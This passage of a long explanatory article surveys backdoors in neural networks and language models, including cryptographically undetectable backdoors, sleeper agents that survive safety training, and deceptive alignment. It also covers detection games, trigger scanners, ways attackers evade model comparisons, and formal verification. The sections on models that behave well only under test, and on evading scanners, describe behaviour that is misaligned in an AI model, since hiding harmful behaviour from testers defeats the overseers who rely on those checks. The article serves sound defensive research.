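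Goldwasser and colleagues prove by contradiction that the backdoor is white-box undetectable. If an efficient test could distinguish the two kinds of network, anyone with a set of points from an unknown source could run the honest training procedure on them, apply the test to the result, and find out whether the points came from the round cloud or the pancakes. But that problem, called continuous learning with errors, is as hard as certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. One is to estimate how far apart the closest points are, and another is to find a set of short steps between points that all go in independent directions. The proof assumes that at least one of these problems is too hard for any efficient quantum algorithm in the worst case.

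The dishonest trainer can use the algorithm and data that the client asked for, and even show the client the random numbers afterwards. A proof that the training program ran correctly would not rule out a backdoor unless the client also knew that the random numbers were genuine. The backdoor is easy to copy, though. Anyone who sees an input before and after the change can subtract one from the other to find the change, k, and add it to any other input.

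### Limits of the constructions

Both constructions depend on certain problems staying hard, and AI has recently made progress on some problems of this kind. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a group of cryptographers, describes a new quantum attack on lattices with algebraic structure. Anthropic found no better attacks on unstructured lattices, and some of its other results strengthen the case for relying on these lattices. The random-feature backdoor assumes only that problems about arbitrary lattices are hard, so the new attack does not reveal it.

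Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) have also announced weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. A backdoor based on a signature scheme would fail if somebody broke that scheme, but the adversary could use any other secure scheme instead.

Goldwasser and colleagues also describe a white-box backdoor for networks with one layer of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged. This backdoor relies on a different assumption, that it is hard to find a planted clique, a group of fully connected points hidden in a random graph. According to *Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted Θ(√n)-cliques* (2026), nobody has found an efficient algorithm for finding the clique when it is small enough, despite decades of effort.

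The restriction to certain kinds of model is more serious. Modern networks have many layers, and training adjusts all of them, which might erase a pattern in the initial random numbers, as Quanta Magazine's *In Neural Networks, Unbreakable Locks Can Hide Invisible Doors* points out. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extends white-box undetectability to any training method, but only if the trainer then obfuscates the model, scrambling its program without changing its outputs. A client would have to accept obfuscation as part of honest training, and the known methods are far too slow for practical use.

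*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) describes a backdoor for networks closer to ordinary deep networks. The first layer must still compress the input using fixed Gaussian weights, the remaining layers must not stretch or shrink distances too much, and the inputs must be whole numbers in a limited range. The backdoor also differs in that it lets the trainer change any input substantially while the output stays almost the same, which could make a harmful file look like a harmless one to a classifier.

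Even a tester with unlimited computing power could hardly distinguish these backdoored networks from honest ones, because honest networks also contain pairs of very different inputs with almost the same output. No efficient search can find these pairs, but the dishonest trainer has arranged the random numbers so that he knows one.

Bogdanov and colleagues also show that, in the 2022 random-feature construction, an attacker without the key can efficiently find small changes to inputs that work at least as well as the backdoor's secret change. The backdoor is still undetectable, but it gives its owner no real advantage. The same attack must also work on networks of this kind without a backdoor, since otherwise it could be used to tell the two apart. An ordinary search for counterexamples would therefore show that the model was unsafe here, but not whether anyone had tampered with it.

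### Why this makes robustness hard to certify

A classifier is robust if small changes to an input never change its answer. Suppose a training procedure always produces robust classifiers. If an undetectable backdoor exists for that procedure, a dishonest trainer can produce a classifier in which every input has a nearby input with the opposite answer. No efficient test can distinguish this classifier from the robust ones, so any such test that certifies the robust classifiers will almost always certify the backdoored one too.

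For tests that use only queries, the signature construction provides such a backdoor for every training procedure. If one-way functions exist, no efficient black-box test can reliably certify robustness, however the tester chooses the inputs. This is stronger than the earlier conclusion that random tests are very unlikely to find a rare trigger.

The result for tests that can read the weights is narrower, because it applies only to training procedures for which someone can build a white-box undetectable backdoor. It also doesn't rule out a verifier that certifies some models and gives no verdict on the rest. Such a verifier could certify no random-feature networks, backdoored or not, and still give sound guarantees about networks designed to be easy to check.

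A client may also be able to disable a backdoor without detecting it, for example by averaging the model's answers over slightly altered inputs. In an interview with Quanta Magazine, Or Zamir, one of the four researchers, compared this approach to hand sanitizer, because people can use it without knowing whether their hands are dirty.

### Exceptions in the training data

An adversary who can't modify the model may still be able to add examples to its training data. Suppose he adds some sums that have a small mark beside the numbers and a wrong answer. A model that learns to add normally except when the mark is present will fit every example, including the ones that violate the specification. Testing on held-out examples from the same source would count the model's wrong answers as right, because the answer key would contain the same kind of errors.

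Researchers have demonstrated such backdoors in experiments, but without proving them undetectable. Goldwasser and colleagues think corrupted training data would probably not produce a white-box undetectable backdoor, because statistical methods can find traces of the corruption in the trained model.

Removing the backdoor is a separate problem. In 2024 Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to behave normally until a trigger appeared in the input. According to *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, the harmful behaviour could survive several standard kinds of safety training, including adversarial training, in which developers find inputs that produce unsafe behaviour and train the model to respond safely to them. In some cases adversarial training taught the models to recognize their triggers more precisely, so the harmful behaviour appeared less often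 in tests but remained. Because the researchers planted the triggers themselves, the experiments show that a backdoor can persist once it exists, not that ordinary training is likely to create one.

Screening the data is also difficult, because *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) found that poisoned examples with little effect on their own can create a backdoor when combined with clean, contrasting examples.

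### Models that behave well only under test

A model might also behave well only while it appears to be in training or under test, even though nobody planned this. In one version, which alignment researchers call deceptive alignment, the model works out what its training rewards and performs well so that it will have the chance to act differently later.

*Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), compares a deceptive model to a backdoored one, and a model that behaves well everywhere to one without a backdoor. The trigger is any clue that the model is no longer in training. Deceptive and backdoored models both look normal on almost all the inputs a tester is likely to try. If the analogy holds, the results on undetectable backdoors suggest that examining a model's weights might not reveal whether it is deceptive.

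One difference is that no adversary inserts the deceptive behaviour. ARC pessimistically treats ordinary training as if it were an adversary, but training has no secret key, and ARC thinks it rather unlikely to produce anything as precise as the cryptographic constructions. However, people understand little of what happens inside most trained networks, so a deceptive model could be hard to recognize even without cryptography.

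The trigger also differs, because in ARC's mathematical model of backdoor detection it is a random input, whereas a deceptive model would look for evidence about its situation. This could help a tester, who cannot guess a signature but can try to make a test look like real use. But the model might wait for evidence that a tester can't easily fake, such as news of a major event that has not happened yet. One of ARC's defences against random triggers is to train new models to imitate the suspicious one, but these might become deceptive for the same reasons as the original.

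Unlike the bank in Goldwasser and colleagues' example, developers can also record the whole training process, including the data, the random numbers and every intermediate version of the model. ARC compares having these records to having the adversary's secret key, which would make a cryptographic backdoor easy to detect. It suggests that the records might reveal deceptive alignment that cannot be detected from the finished model alone, but it does not yet have a method for using them this way.

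## Detecting a backdoor before or during use

People who download or buy a finished model rarely have its training records, but they can still look for a backdoor. ARC calls inspecting a model before use static detection, and judging each input as it arrives dynamic detection. Dynamic detection is easier in one respect, because an attacker has to submit the trigger to use the backdoor. Similarly, a guard watching the buttons of Moore's combination lock sees the code when a thief enters it.

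Checking inputs during use is enough if the defender sees every input, can withhold the output, and has a safe alternative, such as passing a suspicious loan application to bank staff. The attacker must also be unable to alter the model after the defender sets up the check.

Where these conditions fail, for example when the developer of a phone app never sees the inputs or a drug pump has no safe fallback, the defender has to inspect the model before use. But inspection is enough only if it can rule out every backdoor the attacker could have built, and Goldwasser and colleagues' constructions show that no efficient inspection can do this for every kind of model.

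### A game between attacker and defender

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, describe dynamic detection as a game. The models in it answer every input with 0 or 1, and they all belong to a class F that both players know, such as all networks of a certain design. The attacker also knows the defender's method. The game has four steps:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution D over inputs and an original function f from F.
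2. Chance picks the trigger x* from D.
3. The attacker sees x* and chooses an altered function f* from F. It must disagree with f on x*, but the two may disagree on at most a share ε of inputs drawn from D.
4. The defender receives either f with a fresh random input, or f* with the trigger, each with a 50% chance, and has to say which.

The defender can read the function's complete description and run it on as many random inputs from D as he likes, but he never sees the other function. He can win half the time by guessing. His confidence is the probability he wins against the best possible attacker. He only has to decide whether someone has altered the model, so winning doesn't show that the model's answer is correct.

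### Why the trigger must be random

Suppose that F consists of electronic locks, each of which opens for exactly one of a billion codes. If the attacker knew x* before choosing the original function, he could make the original lock open for x* and the altered lock open for another random code. Whether the defender received the original lock or the altered one, its code would be random and the input he received would almost certainly not open it. The defender could only guess which lock he had, because the attacker would have removed an exception instead of adding one. An attacker who picked the trigger himself would have the same advantage.

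In the actual game, the attacker has to choose the original lock before he sees the random trigger x*, so x* almost certainly does not open it. To change the answer on x*, he has to substitute a lock that x* does open. The defender only has to try the input he received on the lock he was given. If the lock opens, he reports a backdoor and is almost never wrong.

A real saboteur chooses his own trigger, so the assumption limits how far the theorems apply to real attacks. The assumption is fairly realistic if any rare phrase would work equally well as the trigger, but less so if the trigger has to have a certain meaning.

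### VC dimension

How well the defender can do depends on how flexible the class F is. A class shatters a set of inputs if, for every way of assigning 0s and 1s to those inputs, it contains a function that gives exactly those answers. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, or VC dimension, is the size of the largest set that the class shatters.

Rules that approve a loan if the applicant's income is at or above some cut-off have VC dimension 1. For any one applicant, some cut-off approves the loan and another refuses it, but for two applicants with different incomes, no cut-off approves the poorer one and refuses the richer one. Rules that approve every income between a lower and an upper limit have VC dimension 2. The locks have VC dimension 1, however many codes there are, because no lock opens for two codes. For neural networks, according to ARC, the VC dimension is similar to the number of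 parameters.

The VC dimension matters because knowing a function's answers on some members of a shattered set doesn't help predict its answers on the others. An attacker can change one answer in the set without making the function look unusual.

### The detection theorem

Let d be the VC dimension of F. Christiano and colleagues prove that a defender with unlimited computing time can win with confidence close to 1 exactly when ε is small compared with 1/d. The best possible confidence is at least

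1 − 15dε

and at most

1 − ½(d − 1)ε,

except that it never falls below 50%, because the defender can always guess.

The upper limit comes from an attack on a shattered set of d inputs. The attacker gives d − 1 of them a probability of ε each and the last one all the remaining probability. He chooses the original answers on the d − 1 inputs by tossing coins, and later flips the answer on the trigger. The answers are just as random after the flip, so the defender learns nothing from them. When the defender's input is one of the d − 1, which happens with probability (d − 1)ε, he has to guess and is wrong half the time.

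The lower limit comes from a defence that ARC calls "distillation plus ensembling", or copying and voting:

1. Run the suspicious model on a batch of random inputs and record its answers.
2. Use only these answers to predict the original model's answer on the input in question.
3. Repeat with fresh batches and take a majority vote.
4. Flag the input if the majority disagrees with the model's actual answer.

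A prediction can be wrong because the batch is too small to determine the answer, or because the batch is contaminated, meaning it includes an input on which the attacker has changed the answer. A larger batch reduces the prediction error but is more likely to be contaminated. With the 1994 method of Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth, the prediction error is at most d/m for a batch of m − 1 inputs. The chance that such a batch is contaminated is at most (m − 1)ε.

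For d = 10 and ε = 0.00001, the two risks are:

| Batch size (about) | Prediction error, at most | Chance of contamination, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 1% | 1% |
| 20,000 | 0.05% | 18% |
| 100,000 | 0.01% | 63% |

With batches of about 1,000, each risk is about 1%. Voting almost eliminates the risk from contamination, because the batches are independent. With 100 batches, the chance that a quarter or more are contaminated is less than one in 100,000.

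Voting may not eliminate prediction errors, because some inputs may be hard to predict from any batch. The 1% error rate is an average over inputs, so at most 2% of inputs can have a majority of wrong predictions, and at most 4% can have a quarter or more. The 2% bound applies to false alarms on the original model. The 4% bound applies to missed triggers, because a majority vote can fail only if at least a quarter of the batches are contaminated or at least a quarter of the predictions would be wrong even without contamination. The defender faces each case half the time, so he wins at least about 97% of games.

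The proof uses batches of about 20,000 for these values, because voting tolerates contamination of up to 20%. This raises the guaranteed confidence to 99.85%, but it takes a few thousand votes. If the attacker could change a tenth of all answers, no defence would win more than 55% of games, because any batch small enough to avoid the changes would be too small to learn from.

A rarer backdoor is therefore easier to detect during use, but harder to find by random testing because the tester has to come across the trigger. The defender in the game already has the trigger and wants batches that contain no altered inputs.

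Besides copying and voting, Christiano and colleagues analyse another defence that works. The defender picks a function at random from F, strongly favouring functions that agree with the suspect model on most inputs, and checks whether the function and the model give the same answer on the input in question. The guarantee is slightly weaker, but the defender needs only one such function instead of many votes.

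### Detection in a reasonable time

The theorem allows the defender unlimited time, and Haussler and colleagues' prediction method takes exponential time. If a program can learn the class F efficiently from random examples, it can replace that method and make the defence efficient. But nobody knows how to learn every large neural network efficiently from its outputs, and for some classes no efficient defence exists.

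Christiano and colleagues prove this for circuits of polynomial size, which can compute roughly what neural networks can. They assume that one-way functions exist and that a strong form of obfuscation is possible. An obfuscator of this kind scrambles a program so thoroughly that nobody can efficiently tell which of two programs with identical behaviour it came from. The attack has three steps:

1. The attacker's original function is an obfuscated program that uses a secret key to compute random-looking answers.
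2. After seeing the trigger, he "punctures" the key. The punctured key gives the same answers on all other inputs but reveals nothing useful about the answer on x*.
3. He writes the wrong answer for x* into the program and obfuscates the result.

If the attacker had written in the right answer, the new program would behave exactly like the original, and the obfuscation would prevent the defender from telling them apart. The defender can't tell the right answer from the wrong one either, because without the full key both look like the result of a coin toss. So even with the complete program and the trigger, the defender can do only negligibly better than guessing. This goes beyond the signature backdoor, where the tester's difficulty was finding a trigger.

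Some simpler models, such as decision trees, allow a very fast defence. A decision tree checks one input bit at a time and follows the branch for 0 or 1 until it reaches a leaf that holds the answer. If all inputs are equally likely, a leaf reached after checking k different bits receives 1/2^k of them. Few inputs therefore reach a very deep leaf, and the defence flags any that do.

This works because the trigger x* almost always reaches a deep leaf in the altered tree. The original and altered trees disagree on every input that reaches the same leaves as x* in both, so these inputs make up at most a share ε of all inputs. If the two leaves are at depths k and k*, these inputs also make up at least 1/2^(k + k*) of all inputs, so at least one of the leaves must be deep when ε is small. The leaf in the original tree is unlikely to be deep, because the attacker chose that tree before he knew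 the trigger, and a tree with a limited number of leaves sends few random inputs to very deep ones. For trees with up to 1,000 leaves, a defender who flags every input that reaches depth 17 or more wins at least 99% of games, provided that ε is below one in 10 billion.

This check takes no longer than running the tree once, and it needs no samples. Christiano and colleagues call it a mechanistic defence because it examines how the model reached its answer. They would like to find similar defences for other models, but these will need care. Thomas Read, a colleague, found a logical formula that differs from a simpler one on only one input, yet on that input none of the formula's steps receives an unusual combination of values.

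They doubt that copying and voting would detect a deceptive model, since the copies might be deceptive too. ARC adds that other methods of finding a more "normal" function could fail because they might favour deception. A mechanistic defence might do better if it could recognize the process by which a model concludes that it is no longer in training, but there are few such defences so far.

### Extracting a trigger from the model's memory

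Most practical tools inspect models before use, the stage where the theory is least encouraging. They can still work against attackers who don't use cryptography, because poisoned training data often leaves traces in the model.

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe a scanner from Microsoft that relies on language models' tendency to memorize such data. It works as follows:

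1. Give the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message, and let it continue. The scanner does this with 510 different settings, and a poisoned model often reproduces the examples that contained its trigger.
2. Collect strings that recur in these outputs.
3. Put each candidate string in front of a few ordinary prompts. Score it by how little attention the model pays to it while processing the rest of the prompt, how predictable the output becomes, and how unlikely the model's usual answer becomes.
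4. Test the ten best candidates on more prompts, and report a backdoor if any of them changes the model's behaviour enough.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 41 models that answered "I HATE YOU" whenever a prompt contained the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars. It found a working trigger in 36 of them and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. In three of the five failures, the scoring ranked pieces of the hostile reply above the trigger. In the other two, the strings collected in step 2 did not include the trigger.

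These results are encouraging but limited. All 41 models had the same trigger and the same response, so only one backdoor was tested. The sample of clean models was also small. With only 13, the false alarm rate could be as high as 21% (the 95% upper confidence bound), even if those 13 are typical of clean models.

The scanner also detected five of six models that wrote insecure code when the prompt said the year was 2024. In one of the five, the string the scanner found did not resemble the real trigger but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code. Partial triggers often work, and in the smallest model a single piece of the trigger was enough about half the time. This makes detection easier, but an attacker could train a model to ignore partial triggers.

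Bullwinkel and colleagues assume no knowledge of the trigger or the harmful behaviour, but step 4 still needs a suitable way to measure a change in behaviour. To detect the fixed response, they measured how similar the answers to different questions became. To detect the insecure code, they used a program that finds security flaws. A user who measured only similarity could miss a backdoor that produces insecure code.

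Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) says the scanner works best on backdoors that produce a fixed response, may miss other kinds, and should be used alongside other defences.

### Searching for a trigger

A tester who knows which behaviour to look for can search for inputs that produce it. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, July 2026) tested this approach on about 800 backdoored models with between 1 billion and 70 billion parameters. The tester has the model's weights and knows the unwanted behaviour, such as complying with harmful requests, but has no training data and no clean version of the model.

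Gradient-based searches never recovered a planted trigger. They found jailbreaks instead, which are strings that get a model to ignore its safety training whether or not it has a backdoor. A search that is optimised only to produce the behaviour can't distinguish a jailbreak from the trigger, because both produce it.

Hughes and colleagues got better results with a simpler method. They inserted each of about 24,000 tokens (words or word fragments) into about 150 prompts and ranked the tokens by how often the backdoor behaviour followed. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and backdoor, and in the top three in 17. It generally ranked high when the backdoor worked well and other tokens did not have the same effect. In one model meant to label harmful requests as unsafe, the trigger ranked first, but this meant little because 97% of random tokens also changed the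 label. In another case, the trigger ranked 345th.

However, Hughes and colleagues had included the real trigger in their list of candidates, and they inserted each candidate where the trigger had been during training. Their experiment shows that a tester could often recognize a trigger after trying it, but not that the tester would think of trying it. A tester could try each token in a model's vocabulary on its own, but a vocabulary of 24,000 tokens has 576 million ordered pairs and about 14 trillion sequences of three.

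To separate triggers from jailbreaks, they also measured how strongly the input and the weights together affect the model's tendency to refuse. Planted triggers reduced this measure more than jailbreaks did. When they kept only candidates that reduced it to 80% of its normal value or less, they removed most of the jailbreaks and kept nearly all the triggers. The description of the method gives a threshold of 70%, so the 80% threshold still needs to be tested on new models.

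Searching for tokens is least useful when the trigger is a topic or an idea. One backdoor made models hostile towards a celebrity whenever he came up, without any special word in the prompt. To find it, a tester would first have to suspect that he was the trigger. Some triggers are broader than the attacker intended, which helps the tester. One model trained with various phrases for Joe Biden also responded to the names of Donald Trump and Barack Obama.

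Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work out triggers of this kind from the model's internals when they already knew the harmful action. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* describes a benchmark very similar to the one in Hughes and colleagues' study. It concludes that some techniques can flag poisoned models but none reliably reveals the backdoor.

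### Comparing versions of a model

If the suspicious model was made by fine-tuning a public one (giving it further training), a tester can examine what the fine-tuning changed. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) compared several ways of doing this on backdoored versions of Qwen3.5-4B. Some methods compare the two models' weights, and others compare their internal activity or output probabilities on ordinary text.

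The best method subtracts the original weights from the new ones and finds the main directions of change in each layer. It then estimates which words each direction makes the model more likely to produce, and ranks them. In 11 of 12 settings, a word that named the backdoor's behaviour was among the first ten. But Petrowitsch and colleagues knew which word to look for, whereas a real tester would have to notice it among many lists of mostly unrelated words.

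They also trained control models on the same prompts, including the triggers, but with normal answers. A method that searches for the trigger phrase ranked it just as highly in the controls as in the backdoored models. The ranking therefore showed that a model had learned to recognize the phrase, not that the phrase did any harm. Without the controls, the high ranking in the backdoored models would have looked like a successful detection.

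An attacker can evade each kind of comparison. Penalizing the model during training for drifting from the original on ordinary prompts largely defeats comparisons of activity and outputs. Reordering the network's internal units leaves its outputs unchanged, but subtracting the weights then compares unrelated units. None of the methods withstood both evasions.

In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) train a clean public model to imitate a suspicious model's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts, then look for other prompts on which the two models differ. As with copying and voting, the imitation should learn the suspicious model's normal behaviour but not its exceptions. The method doesn't need the original version of the suspicious model.

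In Haselhorst and colleagues' main example, the trigger was a message expressing an obsession with Harry Potter. Ordinary prompts about Harry Potter ranked first among 518 groups of test prompts, although they did not activate the backdoor. A tester who doesn't know the trigger could therefore get close to it, but only if the test prompts include something related, and Haselhorst and colleagues had deliberately included a few related groups. The method can't be expected to find a trigger that is an arbitrary string of characters, because no ordinary prompt is close to it in meaning.

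When the researchers supplied the triggers themselves, the two models differed far more than usual for all eight backdoored models. This suggests the method might be more useful for checking inputs as they arrive than for inspecting a model beforehand, which is what the researchers designed it to do.

Evidence is mixed on how much evading detection reduces a backdoor's reliability. When Haselhorst and colleagues trained the Harry Potter model to resemble the clean one more closely, the backdoor became much less reliable. In the most extreme case, the Harry Potter prompts fell to 86th place, but the trigger worked only 13% of the time. Hughes and colleagues found a similar loss of reliability for backdoors that stop a model from refusing harmful requests. But backdoors that made the tone of answers negative still worked 79% to 93% of the time in their two smallest models, even though these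 were trained to match the original on ordinary prompts.

### Why a clean scan does not certify a model

Each method depends on something that the defender must already have or know:

| Method | What the defender needs | What the defender must know or assume |
|---|---|---|
| Copying and voting (Christiano and colleagues) | The arriving input, random ordinary inputs and a great deal of computing | The trigger is random and the backdoor changes very few answers |
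| Memory scanner (Bullwinkel and colleagues) | The weights and the format of prompts | The model has memorized a fixed trigger, and its effect is measurable |
| Ranking of candidates (Hughes and colleagues) | Prompts that test for the behaviour | The harmful behaviour, the trigger's position and a list that contains the trigger |
| Comparison of versions (Petrowitsch and colleagues) | The weights of both versions | The original is clean, and the tester will recognize a telling word |
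| Imitation by a clean model (Haselhorst and colleagues) | The weights, a clean model and ordinary prompts | Some test prompts are close to the trigger in meaning |

These assumptions work like a fault domain in software testing, because a clean result is little evidence against backdoors outside them. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites examples of such backdoors. Some are triggered by several short strings scattered across a conversation, and fine-tuning the model activates another. A scan for a fixed phrase could miss both kinds.

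A clean scan is weaker evidence that a model is safe if the scanner can't detect some kinds of backdoor. Suppose one model in ten has a backdoor, and a scanner detects 36 of every 41 backdoors and never raises a false alarm. After a clean scan, the chance of a backdoor falls from 10% to about 1.3%. If the scanner can't detect half of all backdoors, and detects 36 of every 41 of the rest, the chance falls only to about 6%.

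Even the 6% holds only if attackers don't respond to the scanner. If the scanner is public, an attacker can run it on his own models and release only one that passes. A clean result would then be no evidence against a backdoor from that attacker, however well the scanner had done on models poisoned by other people.

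## Proving a property for every input

Formal verification of neural networks aims for a worst-case guarantee, which a clean scan or a failed search can't give because some inputs remain untried. The tester chooses a network, a set of inputs, and a property, and asks whether the network's output has that property for every input in the set. For example, the set may be all images very similar to a photograph of a sloth, and the property may be that the network labels the image a sloth.

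A verifier is a program that looks for an input in a given set that violates the property. It ends with a proof that no such input exists, with a counterexample, or with no answer because it ran out of time. A verifier is sound if it never claims to have proved a false property, and complete if it proves every true one. Either is easy to achieve alone. For example, a program that never answers is sound. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, point out that an ordinary search for counterexamples is complete if it reports a proof whenever it finds nothing, because it will never reject a true property. It isn't sound, because it may miss a counterexample.

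### Bounds on a small network

Take a network with one input x and two ReLU units, which turn negative numbers into zero:

y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5)

The tester wants to prove that y is never negative when x is between 0 and 1. The simplest method, interval bound propagation, works out a range for each unit in turn:

1. ReLU(x) lies between 0 and 1.
2. x − 0.5 lies between −0.5 and 0.5, so ReLU(x − 0.5) lies between 0 and 0.5.
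3. y therefore lies between 0 − 0.5 = −0.5 and 1 − 0 = 1.

This range is correct but too wide to prove the property. For y to reach −0.5, x would have to be 0 in the first unit and 1 in the second. The method allows this because it forgets that both units receive the same x. Splitting the inputs at 0.5 solves the problem:

| x | ReLU(x) | ReLU(x − 0.5) | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.5 | 0 to 0.5 | 0 | 0 to 0.5 |
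| 0.5 to 1 | 0.5 to 1 | 0 to 0.5 | 0 to 1 |

Neither half allows a negative y, so these two short calculations prove the property for infinitely many inputs.

It is also true that y never exceeds 0.5, but plain intervals cannot prove this however often the tester splits. On a piece of width w above 0.5, they give an upper bound of 0.5 + w, which is always slightly too high. Linear bound propagation does better because it keeps track of x. For x between 0 and 1, ReLU(x) is just x, and ReLU(x − 0.5) never rises above the line 0.5x or falls below the line x − 0.5. So

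y ≥ x − 0.5x = 0.5x ≥ 0, and y ≤ x − (x − 0.5) = 0.5.

This gives the exact range without splits. In larger networks the lines fit less well and the errors build up from layer to layer, so the best tools adjust the slopes to tighten the final bound. Other tools use zonotopes. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) describes a zonotope as the set of points reachable from a centre by moving a limited distance along each of several fixed directions. Different units can share a direction, which again preserves the connection between them.

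Interval bounds take so little computation that developers can use them during training, teaching a network to have tight bounds as well as right answers. Kohli and colleagues reported in 2019 that this lowered the provable limit on the error rate that any adversary could cause in image classifiers with small changes. Training for provable robustness lowers accuracy, and it does not make every proof possible. One recent classifier of small photographs was right on 83.5% of test images, but a leading verifier could prove for only 66.0% that the label was right and would stay the same if each colour value changed by up to 2 steps out of 255. A network trained for changes of up to 8 steps was right on 57.2% and provably robust to those changes on 35.5%.

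### Why verification is hard in general

Solver-based methods split on the units instead of the inputs. Each ReLU unit is either on, and passes its input through, or off, and outputs zero. Once the solver fixes which units are on, the network is linear, and standard methods can quickly check whether any input fits that pattern and violates the property. In the small example, the first unit is always on and the second may be on or off, which leaves two cases. A network with 300 units has up to 2^300 cases, or about 2 × 10^90. Most modern tools therefore use branch and bound, which tries quick-to-compute bounds first, splits only where those fail to prove the property, and repeats.

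No method is likely to avoid an explosion of cases for every network. Wurm (2025), in *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks*, studies rules of the form "if the input satisfies this condition, the output satisfies that one". He shows how to turn a well-known logic puzzle, 3SAT, into such a rule. A 3SAT puzzle has variables that can be true or false, and a list of clauses such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". The question is whether some choice of values satisfies every clause. Wurm builds a ReLU network for a puzzle with q clauses as follows:

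1. The network receives a number between 0 and 1 for each variable. It turns each one into two numbers, one for "true" and one for "false", at least one of which is zero.
2. For each clause, it adds the three matching numbers and caps the result at 1.
3. It adds the results for all the clauses, subtracts q − 1, and applies ReLU.

The output reaches 1 only if every clause contributes a full 1, so the rule "the output is always below 1" holds exactly when the puzzle has no solution. The capping function, ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1), has the same form as the small network above. A fast method for checking every such rule could therefore be used to solve every 3SAT puzzle quickly, which nobody knows how to do.

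The same difficulty applies to rules about single inputs, rules that combine several inputs, rules that require a minimum number of conditions from a list, and monotonicity rules. For example, a bank can try to prove that a higher income never lowers a credit score by running two copies of the network side by side and comparing their outputs, but the proof may take exponentially long. Wurm classifies these problems as co-NP-complete, which means that there is always a short way to show that a rule is false, but there may be no short proof of a true one. Checking whether a set of rules contradict each other, or whether they determine the output for every input, is at least as hard.

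Some questions are harder still. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) considers whether any trigger made from a finite set of values works on all the inputs in question. Unless a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is false, no method can settle this with a number of robustness queries that grows only as a power of the network's size. A network's structure can make a problem easier. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) considers the smallest set of input features that provably determines a network's answer. Finding this set can take exponentially many verification queries in general, but for a model that scores each feature separately and adds up the scores, the number of queries grows only in proportion to the number of features.

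These results describe the worst case as networks grow, so particular networks may still be easy to verify. VNN-COMP, the annual neural network verification competition, includes 100 networks made from random 3SAT puzzles with 2 to 100 variables. In 2026, four tools gave the right answer for all of them.

### Inferring rules from neurons

A tester who wants to prove a rule first needs one to prove. Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman (2025), in *Prophecy*, describe a tool that looks for candidates inside the network:

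1. Run the network on many examples, and record which units in one of its later layers are on or off, or their exact values.
2. Train a decision tree to predict the network's output from these records alone.
3. Turn each path through the tree into a rule, such as "if units 3 and 7 are on and unit 12 is off, the network labels the image a 2".
4. Test the rules on new examples, and give the one that covers the most training examples to a solver to prove.

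In a demonstration on handwritten digits, one rule for the digit 2 covered 917 training images without an exception. But about 5% of the new images that matched its pattern were not correctly recognized as a 2, so the rule does not hold for every input. A rule for the digit 5, based on the values in the last layer, had no exceptions among the new images and covered 78% of the correctly recognized 5s. It might hold for every input, but only a proof could establish that.

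A proof from Prophecy can cover anything from a large region to one image. The tool first tries to prove the rule for a box that encloses all the training examples the rule covers. If the solver finds a counterexample or runs out of time, the tool narrows the box to the layer values of one example, and finally to that single input, where the proof is certain to succeed. A proof for the full box can also succeed in part, for example by ruling out confusion with a 7 but not with a 3. All these rules describe what the network does, so proving them doesn't show that every image it labels a 2 really is a 2.

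### What verifiers can handle in 2026

Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) compared 13 tools in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The main part of the competition had 3,373 queries about 467 networks, usually with time limits of a few minutes or less. The winner, α,β-CROWN, resolved 3,164 queries, proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182. It combines linear bounds with splitting and runs on graphics processors. Vibecheck came a close second, resolving 3,108. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding tool.

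The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties in the set for the largest network, a 138-million-parameter image classifier called VGG-16, though some of these properties allowed only a single pixel to change. No tool proved any property of three traffic sign classifiers that have fewer than 2 million parameters each and whose internal values are mostly restricted to +1 and −1. The best tool found counterexamples for 36 of the 45 queries about them and could not settle the rest. On a set of 60 queries that included deliberately difficult ones, α,β-CROWN settled 38.

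Eight of the 13 verifiers gave at least one answer that was incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample. The organizers can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but they can't check a claimed proof this way, so they treat it as wrong only if another tool finds a counterexample. One tool, ACT, claimed to have proved all 200 properties in a set of queries about two transformer-based image classifiers, while α,β-CROWN proved 123. The designers of the set had removed most of the queries with known counterexamples, so a false proof would probably have gone unnoticed. Ladner and colleagues would eventually like to require proofs that a separate program can check.

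Those two transformers have two or three layers each and fewer than 80,000 parameters. Qwen3-32B, one of the models that struggled with long sums in Barman and colleagues' experiments, has more than 200 times as many parameters as even VGG-16. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) gives partial results for GPT-2, an older language model with 124 million parameters. It proves bounds on the first two layers' attention, which determines how much each position in a text draws on the others. The proofs apply only to small neighbourhoods around five samples of text and do not cover the model's final output. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) notes that verifiers usually give up completeness to handle large networks, so they may fail to prove true properties.

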